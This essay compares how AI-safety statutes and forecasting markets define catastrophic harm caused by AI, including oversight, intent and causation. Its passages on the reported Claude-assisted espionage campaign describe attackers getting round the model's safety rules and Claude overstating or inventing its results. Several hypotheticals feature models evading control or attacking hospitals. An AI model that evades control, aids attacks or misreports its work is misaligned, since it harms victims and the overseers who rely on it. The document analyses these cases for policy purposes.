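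The original RAISE text makes none of these distinctions, so a resolver would directly assess whether the developer's use, storage or release of the model "caused or materially enabled" the deaths.

### A question without the carve-out

A question writer could follow the original RAISE text and omit the carve-out, but the question would then count trivial uses of AI. Many people now use AI models for everyday questions, so a future attacker may well have asked one to translate a label or define a word.

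Suppose there is a 3% chance of a mass-casualty attack in which AI makes no real difference, and an 80% chance that such an attacker will have asked a model something relevant. A question that counted any AI involvement would have about a 2.4% chance of resolving Yes because of such an attack. If the chance of a catastrophe that depended on AI is 2%, more than half of the probability of Yes would come from attacks in which AI made no real difference.

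The reply shows that a question needs some way to exclude trivial help, but a rule about public information is only one option. SB 53 already requires "expert-level assistance" with a weapon and a risk that the developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the harm. Translating a label would fail both tests even without the carve-out for public information. The carve-out matters mainly when the help was substantial but someone could have found it elsewhere.

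An exclusion for public information like SB 53's is roughly right for forecasting questions about new knowledge that AI puts into the world. It excludes too much when the question is about disasters that would not have happened without AI, because an attacker may depend entirely on a model to find and understand material that has been public for years. Some forecasters have written their own versions of the exclusion with this difference in mind.

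## Intent, human oversight and causation

Even if a frontier model gives an attacker information that nobody could have found elsewhere, the resulting deaths meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk only if the model did one of a few listed things and the developer's activities contributed enough to the harm. To check this, a resolver has to know how closely people supervised the model and what would have happened without it.

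### Listed conduct

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the incident has to involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

1. Providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
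3. Evading the control of its developer or user.

The amended RAISE Act has the same list. The two earlier texts have wider lists of crimes, and SB 1047 adds an open-ended item.

| | SB 1047 | Original RAISE text | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts the attack or gives "precise instructions" for it | Only if they fit the item on crimes | The model conducts the attack unsupervised |
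| Crimes | Any in the state's penal code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Human role in those crimes | "Limited" oversight, intervention or supervision | "No meaningful human intervention" | "No meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Evading control | No separate item | No separate item | Separate item |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Nothing | Nothing |

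Suppose an unsupervised model breaks into heating controls and deliberately uses them to set fire to warehouses worth $2 billion. Arson is a crime of intent, so the fire fits both earlier lists, but SB 53 doesn't mention arson. To bring the fire under SB 53, a lawyer would have to argue that the break-in was a cyberattack or that the model evaded someone's control.

SB 53's list also omits conventional weapons. If a model gives a bomb-maker expert help and the bomb kills 300 people, nothing on the list applies. SB 1047's item on other grave harms probably would apply, though a resolver would have to decide what counts as comparable severity.

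SB 53's item on evading control could cover more than its drafters intended. The harm must arise from an incident "involving" a model that evades control, but the text doesn't expressly require the evasion to cause the harm. Suppose attackers tell a model to break into one company's network, and it also breaks into another company's against their orders. Deaths caused by the first break-in might count if a court treats the two break-ins as a single incident.

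### The mental element of a crime

Most serious crimes combine an act with a state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. For example, someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake hasn't committed theft, because they didn't mean to keep something that wasn't theirs. To apply SB 53's test of whether a model's conduct "would constitute" a crime if a human had committed it, a resolver therefore has to decide what the imaginary human was thinking.

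Suppose a frontier model runs the ventilation in an underground factory without supervision. It switches off the fans to save electricity, and 60 workers die.

| What a human who did this was thinking | Likely crime in California | On SB 53's list? | On SB 1047's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the workers to die | Murder | Yes | Yes |
| Knew the danger to life and ignored it | Murder | Yes | Yes |
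| Failed to notice an obvious danger | Involuntary manslaughter | No | Yes |
| Made an ordinary mistake | Usually none | No | No |

The model's commands could be the same in every row. The words about a human would have no purpose if a model could never meet the test, though a lawyer might argue that it can't because it has no mental states. Choosing the row is a harder problem, and SB 53 has no rule for it.

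Under a Rhode Island liability bill, H5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025), if a civil wrong depends on state of mind, a court would presume that the AI model had the state of mind of a person who acted similarly in similar circumstances. The developer could dispute the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems cannot have mental states.

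Weil (2025), a law professor who helped design the legislation, gives a hypothetical example in *The Case for AI Liability*. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence. A person who did all that would obviously intend to steal, so intent is easy to infer. The inference is much weaker for the factory fans, where one command could have been a mistake.

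Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made a similar comparison in April 2026, when the state opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The argument depends on a Florida rule that someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied responsibility. By September, Uthmeier wanted new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (WFSU, 2026).

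The shooting had far fewer victims than any of the catastrophe definitions require, but a larger attack would raise the same difficulty. To convict a human accomplice, prosecutors generally have to prove that the accomplice knew about the plan and meant to help. Chat logs record what the model wrote, but a person who wrote the same answers might have been an accomplice or might have thought the questions were innocent.

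SB 1047 and the original RAISE text expressly included aiding and abetting. SB 53 lists only the crimes themselves, though California law generally treats an accomplice to murder as guilty of murder.

### A cyberattack that people direct

A hypothetical criminal group uses a frontier model to attack the computer systems of hospitals and ambulance services. The model finds weaknesses and writes the code. Four people choose the targets, correct the code and run every command themselves. The attack kills 400 patients. A resolver applying SB 53 would reason as follows:

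1. The group didn't use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. This was a cyberattack, but people supervised all of it.
3. The model did what its users told it to do.
4. Nobody stole the weights, and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer.
5. The deaths don't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

One objection to step 3 is that the model may have evaded its developer's control, since the group probably had to trick it into ignoring its safety rules. But SB 53's list refers to a model that evades control, and in this case the people did the evading.

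SB 1047 would have counted the deaths if the hospitals were critical infrastructure for California, because "precise instructions" from a model were enough. Otherwise, the bill's clause on other grave harms might have applied. The original RAISE text would probably have excluded the attack because people intervened throughout.

If the same four people had used the model's expert help to release a nerve agent, their close supervision would have made no difference under SB 53. The law's drafters may have had a good reason to treat hacking differently, since hackers have always used software tools, including many ordinary programs. But someone who asks whether AI will cause a catastrophe would probably want to count both attacks.

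### An espionage campaign and "meaningful" oversight

Real attacks can fall between full human supervision and none. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one that the company detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

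Anthropic reported no deaths, and SB 53 was not yet in force, so the campaign is useful only as a test of the wording. Most of the figures below come from the full report, but the number of decision points comes from Anthropic's shorter web summary.

| Measure | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work | 80–90% of tactical work | 10–20% of total effort |
| Example of finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
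| Example of extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |
| Critical decision points in each hacking campaign | – | Perhaps 4–6 |

In the two timed examples, people accounted for between 1% and 14% of the total time, which supports the view that there was no meaningful oversight. Someone who spends two minutes on four hours of work can't check much of it, and at its busiest the AI made several requests per second.

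But people chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what data to take. Claude sometimes overstated or invented its results, so the attackers had to check them. By this measure, people controlled the decisions that mattered most. Anthropic's report supports both views, because its summary refers to "minimal human oversight" and a later heading refers to "human supervision".

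The campaign would probably fall outside SB 53's item on unsupervised conduct. The text requires *no* meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision, so one meaningful approval should be enough to exclude an attack. The original RAISE text mentions only intervention, but approving an attack counts as one. SB 1047 refers to "limited" oversight, which fits the campaign much better.

A lawyer could answer that oversight is meaningful only if it might prevent harm, so attackers' approval of their own attack doesn't count. California's instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally helps this argument. But this reading would include every attack by malicious users, however closely they directed the model, and the law's drafters could have achieved that by leaving out the oversight test.

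The choice of reading could change a forecast a great deal. Suppose that people make no decisions after the start in 30% of catastrophic cyberattacks, make a handful in 50%, and direct everything in 20%. The stricter reading would cover 30% of the attacks, while one that doesn't count a handful of decisions as meaningful would cover 80%. The 30% figure would rise if attackers let models do more of the work.

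Anthropic could count the decisions because the attackers used its own service. An attack with an open-weight model might leave no such record.

### An operating error

A disaster can also happen without an attacker. Suppose a water company lets a frontier model control chemical treatment at a plant. A technician installs a new sensor that reports in different units. The model misreads the numbers and adds far too much of a chemical, and 120 people die. The model hides nothing and stops as soon as someone tells it to.

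None of the conduct on SB 53's list fits this case. The deaths might still count as a critical safety incident if this was a "loss of control", a separate kind of incident that requires no listed conduct. But it would be a stretch to say the company lost control of a model that obeyed every instruction it received.

Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE text, whether an unsupervised model's conduct qualifies depends partly on how bad the mistake was. A human operator who ignored an alarm for six hours might be guilty of a crime based on gross negligence, so the same conduct by the model could qualify. An ordinary slip would not qualify, though SB 1047's open-ended item might still cover the deaths.

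H5224 comes closest to covering ordinary mistakes, because it treats a model as if it were "an adult human of sound mind" and includes negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. If a competent engineer would have checked the units, the developer could be liable for the model's failure to check them. The bill sets no minimum number of victims.

It also gives the developer two defenses. The first applies if the model met the standard of care for people who do the same job. The second applies to a "capabilities failure", in which the model performs worse than intended but a person who acted the same way would not have been negligent. For example, the developer would not be liable if the model misread a sensor that a competent engineer would also have misread.

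The Rhode Island bill excludes harm that the model's user intended or could reasonably have anticipated. Its sponsors described it as a narrow bill about accidents (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*, 2025). It therefore covers some operating errors that SB 53 misses, but not attacks that went as the model's user intended.

| Case | SB 53 | SB 1047 | Original RAISE text | H5224 |
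|---|---|---|---|---|
| People direct a cyberattack | No | Yes for California's critical infrastructure; otherwise perhaps | Probably not | No |
| Error that any engineer might have made | No | Perhaps, as another grave harm | No | No |
| Error that a careful engineer would have avoided | No | Perhaps, as another grave harm | No | Yes, unless the water company should have anticipated it |
| Grossly careless error | No | Probably | Probably | Same as the row above |

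H5224 never became law. FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) records that a House committee recommended holding it for further study in February 2025. A successor, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), drops the computing threshold, so it would apply to AI systems of any size. It also strengthens the two defenses, which would also protect a developer from liability under other laws.

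The technology industry opposed both bills. Gilrein (2025), testifying for the trade group TechNet, objected that H5224 would hold developers liable "regardless of the acts of intervening third parties", partly because it doesn't define the user of a model. Gilrein (2026) argued that strict liability is normally reserved for inherently dangerous activities and that the successor bill would remove an incentive to invest in safety. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* also criticizes the Rhode Island approach as a significant departure from the usual treatment of negligence.

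The resolver of a forecasting question could judge a model by the standards of a careful human without making anyone liable, but would still need to know how a competent engineer would have acted.

### Three ideas about cause

The definitions also require a causal connection between the AI and the harm. Lawyers distinguish several ideas that people usually group together under the word "cause".

An act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court gives the example of a man who is poisoned when he already has several diseases. The poison is a but-for cause of his death if he would otherwise have lived, even though the diseases also contributed.

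The case concerned a man who died after taking heroin and several other drugs. Experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but they could not say whether he would have lived without it. Federal law imposes a longer sentence on the seller if death "results from" the drug, and the court ruled that those words require a but-for cause.

The but-for test gives an odd result when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose an attacker asks two companies' models the same question and gets the same correct answer from both. Neither answer is a but-for cause of the attack, because the other would have been enough. This is a problem for a court deciding which company is responsible, but less of a problem for a forecasting question about AI in general, since the attack would not have happened if neither model had existed.

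Courts can deal with such cases by asking whether something was a substantial factor in the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard instruction for civil juries, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. If two factories each leak enough poison to kill all the fish in a river, both leaks can be substantial factors although neither is a but-for cause.

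Outside such cases, the two tests usually agree. The instruction includes an optional sentence saying that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Its notes add that even a very minor force that does cause harm can be a substantial factor. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* covers harm with several causes, and its notes confirm that a negligent person can be liable without being the sole cause.

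Foreseeability narrows responsibility further. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is a but-for cause of a stabbing with that knife, but it normally has no reason to expect the stabbing unless the customer reveals the plan. The Judicial Council of California explains in its notes that the causes of an event may go back to "the dawn of humanity", so courts limit responsibility on public policy grounds. Its *CALCRIM No. 240. Causation*, the equivalent instruction for criminal juries, refers to natural and probable consequences.

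### The causal wording of each text

SB 53 uses different causal phrases in different places. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires the developer's activities to "materially contribute" to the harm. It covers theft of a model's weights that "results in" death or injury, and loss of control "causing" death or injury.

In *Burrage*, the court observed that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a weaker test than "results from". If a California court read SB 53 the same way, it would require a stricter causal connection for one injury after a theft of model weights than for 51 deaths from a biological weapon. The court would not have to follow that reading, because *Burrage* interpreted a federal criminal law, and courts tend to resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favor.

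"Materially contribute" also leaves open how large a contribution has to be. In *Burrage*, the government wanted a test based on contributing causes but could not specify how important a cause had to be. Suppose attackers could have built a weapon in ten months without AI, and a model helped them do it in six. The model may have contributed materially even though the attack would have happened anyway.

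SB 1047 and the original RAISE text instead refer to harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model or its developer's activities, but neither defines the phrase. Enabling something usually means making it possible, so the four months saved might not be enough. A lawyer could reply that "materially" suggests degrees, and that making an attack much easier also enables it.

SB 1047 and SB 53 have similar carve-outs for models combined with other software, but the difference in wording can matter. SB 53, like the New York State Senate version of the amended RAISE Act, excludes the harm if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The California Legislature's text of SB 1047 excludes it if the model did not materially contribute to the *other software's ability* to cause or enable the harm.

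Suppose someone connects a frontier model to an existing program that can shut down a power grid. The model decides when to attack and starts the program, but doesn't improve it. SB 53's carve-out doesn't apply, because starting the program contributed to the harm, but SB 1047's carve-out, read literally, does apply, because the program could already shut down the grid. If the model had only translated the program's menus, both carve-outs would exclude the harm.

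### Harm by an intervening human

The original RAISE text has an extra test for harm that a person inflicts. In the New York State Senate version, such harm does not result from a developer's activities unless all these conditions hold:

1. The activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm.
2. The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the activities.
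3. Someone could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

The test matters most for weapons, because a person will nearly always make or release them. Suppose a company's model has 500 million users, and one of them uses it to work on a pathogen that kills 3,000 people.

The company's release of the model was probably a substantial factor. The company may also have warned in its own safety reports that someone could misuse the model in this way, which would make the attack foreseeable. But it could argue that mass murder by one user in 500 million is not a *probable* consequence of releasing a model. It may be better to consider the chance of an attack by any user, which could be substantial with so many users, but the text doesn't settle which chance matters.

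The condition on prevention is the least suitable for a forecasting question. If the company had taken all reasonable precautions and the attacker had found a way around them that nobody could have blocked, the 3,000 deaths would not count as a critical harm. The condition would exclude disasters that happen even when companies are careful, and forecasters may especially want to know about those disasters.

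Together the conditions could exclude most attacks. Suppose that 80% of otherwise qualifying attacks meet the condition on substantial factors, 60% meet the one on foreseeability and 70% meet the one on prevention. If the conditions are independent, the share that meets all of them is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 34%

In practice they probably overlap, since a company could often have prevented an attack that it could foresee. This overlap would raise the share, but not above 60%, the lowest of the individual figures.

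SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both require a foreseeable risk, but neither requires that the developer could have prevented the harm.

### Proof in court and on a forecasting site

Courts can compel evidence about causes and let each side challenge it. In the Florida investigation, prosecutors reviewed the gunman's chat logs and subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats to harm others. Someone resolving a forecasting question would have to wait for such evidence to become public, and might have to resolve the question before a trial ended.

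A court can also decide a case when the evidence is poor, because one side has the burden of proof. According to the Judicial Council's notes on the civil instruction, a plaintiff generally must show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause of the harm. If the probabilities are even, the defendant wins. When the causal issue is beyond common experience, the plaintiff also needs expert testimony.

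A question writer could adopt the "more likely than not" standard, but it can produce strange results. By the same reasoning as for Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, if AI makes attacks succeed *R* times as often and never makes one fail, the probability that a successful AI-assisted attack depended on AI is

1 − 1/*R*

The probability exceeds 50% only if AI more than doubles the success rate. If a resolver knows nothing else about the attacks, the standard gives the same answer for all of them:

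| How often attacks succeed with AI | Out of 100 successful attacks, number that depended on AI | Number a resolver would count |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as often | 33 | 0 |
| 3 times as often | 67 | 100 |

No attack would count at the trial's central estimate, but all of them would at the top of its range. A resolver would need better evidence about each attack to avoid this all-or-nothing result.

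Every question about harm "caused by AI" needs a causal test, so forecasting platforms have to choose their own causal wording and ask what would have happened without the AI. If a question writer drops the legal wording and writes only "caused by AI", the resolver has to invent a test.

The tests of but-for cause and material contribution are useful in forecasting questions because they exclude trivial uses of AI. Foreseeability and preventability help courts decide who should be held responsible for a disaster, so a question about whether AI caused the disaster can leave them out.

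## Definitions in existing forecasting questions

Forecasters were writing their own definitions of AI-caused harm before any state had enacted one. Most of their questions don't specify a developer, computing threshold or jurisdiction, so they avoid some of the largest gaps in the statutes. But question writers still have to decide how much human direction to allow and what counts as a cause, and their answers are incompatible.

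### The main questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that provides some of the most recent forecasts. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) and members of the public considered disasters of two sizes.

The smaller event in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is an "AI-driven event" that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast of its probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035.

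The larger event is a catastrophe directly caused by AI. It counts only if more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by the end. Experts gave separate forecasts for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
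|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Read literally, the definition also counts people who would have died anyway. Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, but roughly 300 million of the people alive today would normally die over five years, so it would take only a little over 500 million extra deaths to meet the threshold.

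Metaculus has two questions about an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage, and the other at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, in 2021 dollars. Both require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, and they exclude disasters that people ordered an AI to cause or that resulted from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. In November 2025 Metaculus listed the two forecasts at 80% and 40%. The forecast for the larger disaster had been 25% in October 2024, when the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) cited it. The November 2025 listing also included an older question about cyberattacks, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023).

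The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a question in 2024 about how many thousand deaths, or billion dollars in damage, an AI system would cause within three days. The AI must be the primary cause, which Carlini suggests thinking of as "who is legally (or morally) at fault". Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* is a copy on Manifold, a site where people trade mostly with play money. Its prices implied a 15% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage by 2027. Very few people had traded, and the market's expected value was an implausible 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, nearly all of it from a 5% chance on the open-ended top category.

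The three-day limit leaves out slow disasters. If a pathogen killed 3,000 people at a steady rate over 90 days, only 100 of them would die in any three-day period.

Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* sets the threshold at $1 billion or 100 deaths. It values each death at $10 million, so 40 deaths and $600 million in other damage would also be enough. SB 53 does not allow deaths and damage to be combined this way. The Manifold question also requires that the AI be "sufficiently advanced" and that the incident would not have happened without it. In October 2025 the market gave an 8% chance of such an incident by the end of that year, 25% by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 and 71% by the end of 2030.

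Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* relies on outside sources to determine what caused the deaths. By the end of 2035, an official report or a credible article from a major news organization must identify the use or misuse of a deployed AI system as a primary cause of at least 1,000 deaths. The price was 73% after a clarification in December 2025, again with few traders.

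### Why the forecasts are hard to compare

LEAP's experts forecast a 62% chance of their smaller event by 2050. They also gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031, which seems to be conditional on it happening by 2050. If so, their overall forecast for 2031 is about 16%, far below Metaculus's 80% for a malfunction before 2032. Yet LEAP has the lower casualty threshold and appears to include deliberate misuse, both of which should make its forecast higher.

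The money thresholds probably explain much of the difference, since $1 billion in damage is far easier to reach than $100 billion. The forecasters are also different people. Dividing each money threshold by the matching number of deaths shows how little the definitions agree about what is comparable:

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, smaller event | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |
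| Metaculus, larger malfunction | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion | $200 million |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | About $20 million |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 deaths | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Carlini, one unit | 1,000 deaths | $1 billion | $1 million |
| MIT expert study | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | $100,000 |

The last row comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome on current trends. Its examples of catastrophe also include harms that aren't measured in deaths, such as the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's smaller event has the same money threshold but a casualty threshold 20,000 times lower.

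### Comparison with the statutes

The table below compares the questions with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its separate incident for loss of control.

| | Which AI | Harm that people direct | Accidents | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, smaller event | AI in general | Apparently counts | Count | "AI-driven" |
| Metaculus malfunction | AI in general | Excluded | Count, except through negligence | Malfunction "precipitated" the event |
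| Carlini | AI in general | Excluded if people are at fault | Count, unless a person approved the AI's work | Primary cause |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 deaths | "Sufficiently advanced" AI | Counts if the AI does the planning | Count | Would not have happened without AI |
| Manifold, AI "blamed" | Deployed AI | May count | Count | A primary cause |
| SB 53 | Frontier models | Counts for listed weapons, not for cyberattacks | Mostly excluded, except for loss of control | Material contribution, for catastrophic risk |

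None of these questions depends on who trained the model. Manifold's "sufficiently advanced" test is closest to the computing threshold, because it excludes ordinary software bugs and narrow tools such as speech recognition. It sets no number, so the question's author decides what qualifies, and a powerful model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could pass. Forecasters can still ask about responsibility separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper on the MIT study, reports separately on whom experts expect to reduce the risks, whereas SB 53 makes the developer part of its definition of catastrophic risk.

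The location of the disaster seldom matters either. One exception is the question by dschwarz and will_aldred, which required an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country, so an equally expensive attack elsewhere would not have counted. It also required people to "widely" attribute the disaster to an AI cyberattack. The community gave this a 1% chance, and the question resolved No in January 2025.

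A data source can also tie a question to a jurisdiction. LEAP's forecast of cybercrime losses counts only losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

The questions differ most in their causal tests. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024; forecast 2%) requires that the event would have been impossible or extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement in the year before it, which is close to the legal but-for test. Manifold's *AI safety activist causes significant AI catastrophe to slow capabilities development* requires an AI system's design, output, operation or misuse to be a "necessary cause" of the harm.

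Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025* rejects tests of whether an incident could have happened without AI, on the grounds that they would take too much speculation. It instead requires official confirmation that AI was directly involved, for example that AI wrote the faulty code. This requirement would be easier for a resolver to apply, but it would leave out incidents that no official ever explains.

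War makes causation harder still. One Samotsvety forecaster put the chance of artificial superintelligence within ten years at about 40%. The forecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a million deaths if it arrived, and 20% if it didn't. Together these give

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

The first estimate assumed that AI-powered wars count, but a commenter in the same set of forecasts doubted whether they did. LEAP's respondents disagreed in a similar way. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming involved in nearly every route to catastrophe, while others thought the routes that don't involve AI were still substantial. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger is therefore probably about what counts as an AI catastrophe.

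### Accidents and deliberate misuse

The malfunction questions seem almost the reverse of SB 53, since they count accidents and exclude deliberate misuse. We can test this by supposing that each disaster below involves a frontier model and kills 2,000 people, leaving aside Carlini's three-day limit.

| Disaster | Metaculus malfunction | Carlini | Manifold, $1 billion or 100 deaths | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
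| The model misreads a sensor at a water plant and poisons a city | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| People release a pathogen with the model's expert help | No | Probably not | Only if the AI planned it or invented something new | Yes, if the help wasn't public information |
| The model escapes its users' control and attacks hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People direct a cyberattack that uses the model's code | No | No | Probably not | No |

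The first two disasters fit the observation well. But all four definitions include the model that escapes control, and none clearly includes the human-directed cyberattack. SB 53 therefore treats weapons and ordinary operating errors in the opposite way from the malfunction questions, but it treats rogue AI the same way.

The agreement on rogue AI depends on how the resolver treats negligence. If a model escaped control, critics would almost certainly argue that the company should have monitored it better. If the resolver agreed, Metaculus's exclusion for negligence could change the answer from Yes to No. By contrast, when a trader raised a hypothetical case in which people neglected checks that their contract required, the creator of Manifold's market on $1 billion or 100 deaths called it a clear Yes.

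Manifold's market on AI being "blamed" explicitly includes misuse, but it also requires the AI to be in the "operational chain of events", for example by controlling a weapon or making a decision that people follow. A chatbot that explained a pathogen to an attacker six months before the attacker released it might not qualify. The market could therefore exclude the kind of weapons attack that SB 53 covers most clearly.

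LEAP's respondents most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponization by people. SB 53 fits these expectations poorly. It mostly omits operating errors, it covers cyberattacks only if nobody meaningfully supervises them, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, which would rule out much American military use. It best covers weaponization, one of the causes these forecasters mentioned less often.

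### Legal problems in forecasting questions

Manifold has a market with a threshold of $1 billion or 100 deaths, and its author considered how it would treat terrorists who used ChatGPT to build a bomb. The attack would count if the model invented a new type of bomb that made a much bigger explosion, but not if the terrorists built an ordinary bomb that they could have made from a manual. This distinction resembles the "significantly more difficult" test in the early version of SB 1047 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted.

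The author did not say whether it matters if the attackers could have found and understood the manual. The market is broader than SB 53 in that it can count conventional bombs.

A clarification from February 2025 is meant to separate AI that leads from AI that assists. The event counts if someone tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the details to it, but not if the AI is only a research assistant. Many attacks would fall between these, like the 2025 espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work and people made a few important decisions. Another trader asked whether the CrowdStrike software failure would have counted if ChatGPT had written the bug. The question's author was reluctant to blame an AI fully for code that a person had reviewed and submitted. Carlini likewise blames the engineer if a bridge collapses after the engineer reviewed and approved an AI's design, no matter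 how little the engineer understood it.

Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* counts deaths only if the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted its actions, whereas SB 53 requires a catastrophic risk to be foreseeable. A disaster might satisfy both if the developer foresaw the general danger but the operators had no warning of the particular act. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040* includes a requirement similar to the mental element of a crime. The AI must do something that "most smart people" would call malicious, reckless or poor judgment, unless it was correctly following an authorized person's orders.

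Question writers also struggle to define a single incident. Manifold's market on AI being "blamed" requires one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents, but in December 2025 its creator agreed that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would add up over time, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. The question could therefore resolve Yes because of a fleet that caused 1,000 deaths but prevented 9,000. The market on $1 billion or 100 deaths doesn't count cumulative damage, but one of its examples, a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves, sounds cumulative.

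For borderline cases, the author of that market planned to annul any year that had a doubtful incident and no clear one, which would cancel that year's trades. Suppose that a year has a 10% chance of a clear incident, a 20% chance of only a doubtful one and a 70% chance of neither. Since traders get their money back in the doubtful cases, the fair price is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.70) = 12.5%

If half of the doubtful incidents were AI disasters, the true chance would be 20%. One trader objected that annulment would take away profits when the outcome fell between Yes and No, and suggested resolving to a percentage. The author thought fine percentages would be too subjective but considered resolving doubtful cases to 50%. In this example, the fair price would then be 20% (0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20), but only because half of the doubtful incidents were assumed to be AI disasters.

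Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* avoids these arguments by resolving according to whatever Rob Toews, the Forbes writer who made the prediction, later decides. Its 48% probability is therefore partly a forecast of his judgment.

Careful criteria can still exclude an important event. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

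### Questions that borrow a statute's text

Few forecasting questions use statutory wording, and none of the main ones defines its disaster as a "critical harm", a "catastrophic risk" or a "critical safety incident". The clearest examples of statutory wording are two Manifold markets that reproduce SB 1047's definitions of covered models and their derivatives. Both are about which models the law would cover, not about harm.

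Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models* asked whether more than ten organizations would have models covered by the bill in 2029. Although the full legal text was available, the market's creator had to add a rule about when to count OpenAI and Microsoft separately, and asked traders whether Google DeepMind and another part of Alphabet should count as two. The market resolved N/A in October 2024, after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 cover any Open Source model before 2029* asked about developers outside a list of six leading companies. It traded at 45%, and its rules also called for N/A after a veto.

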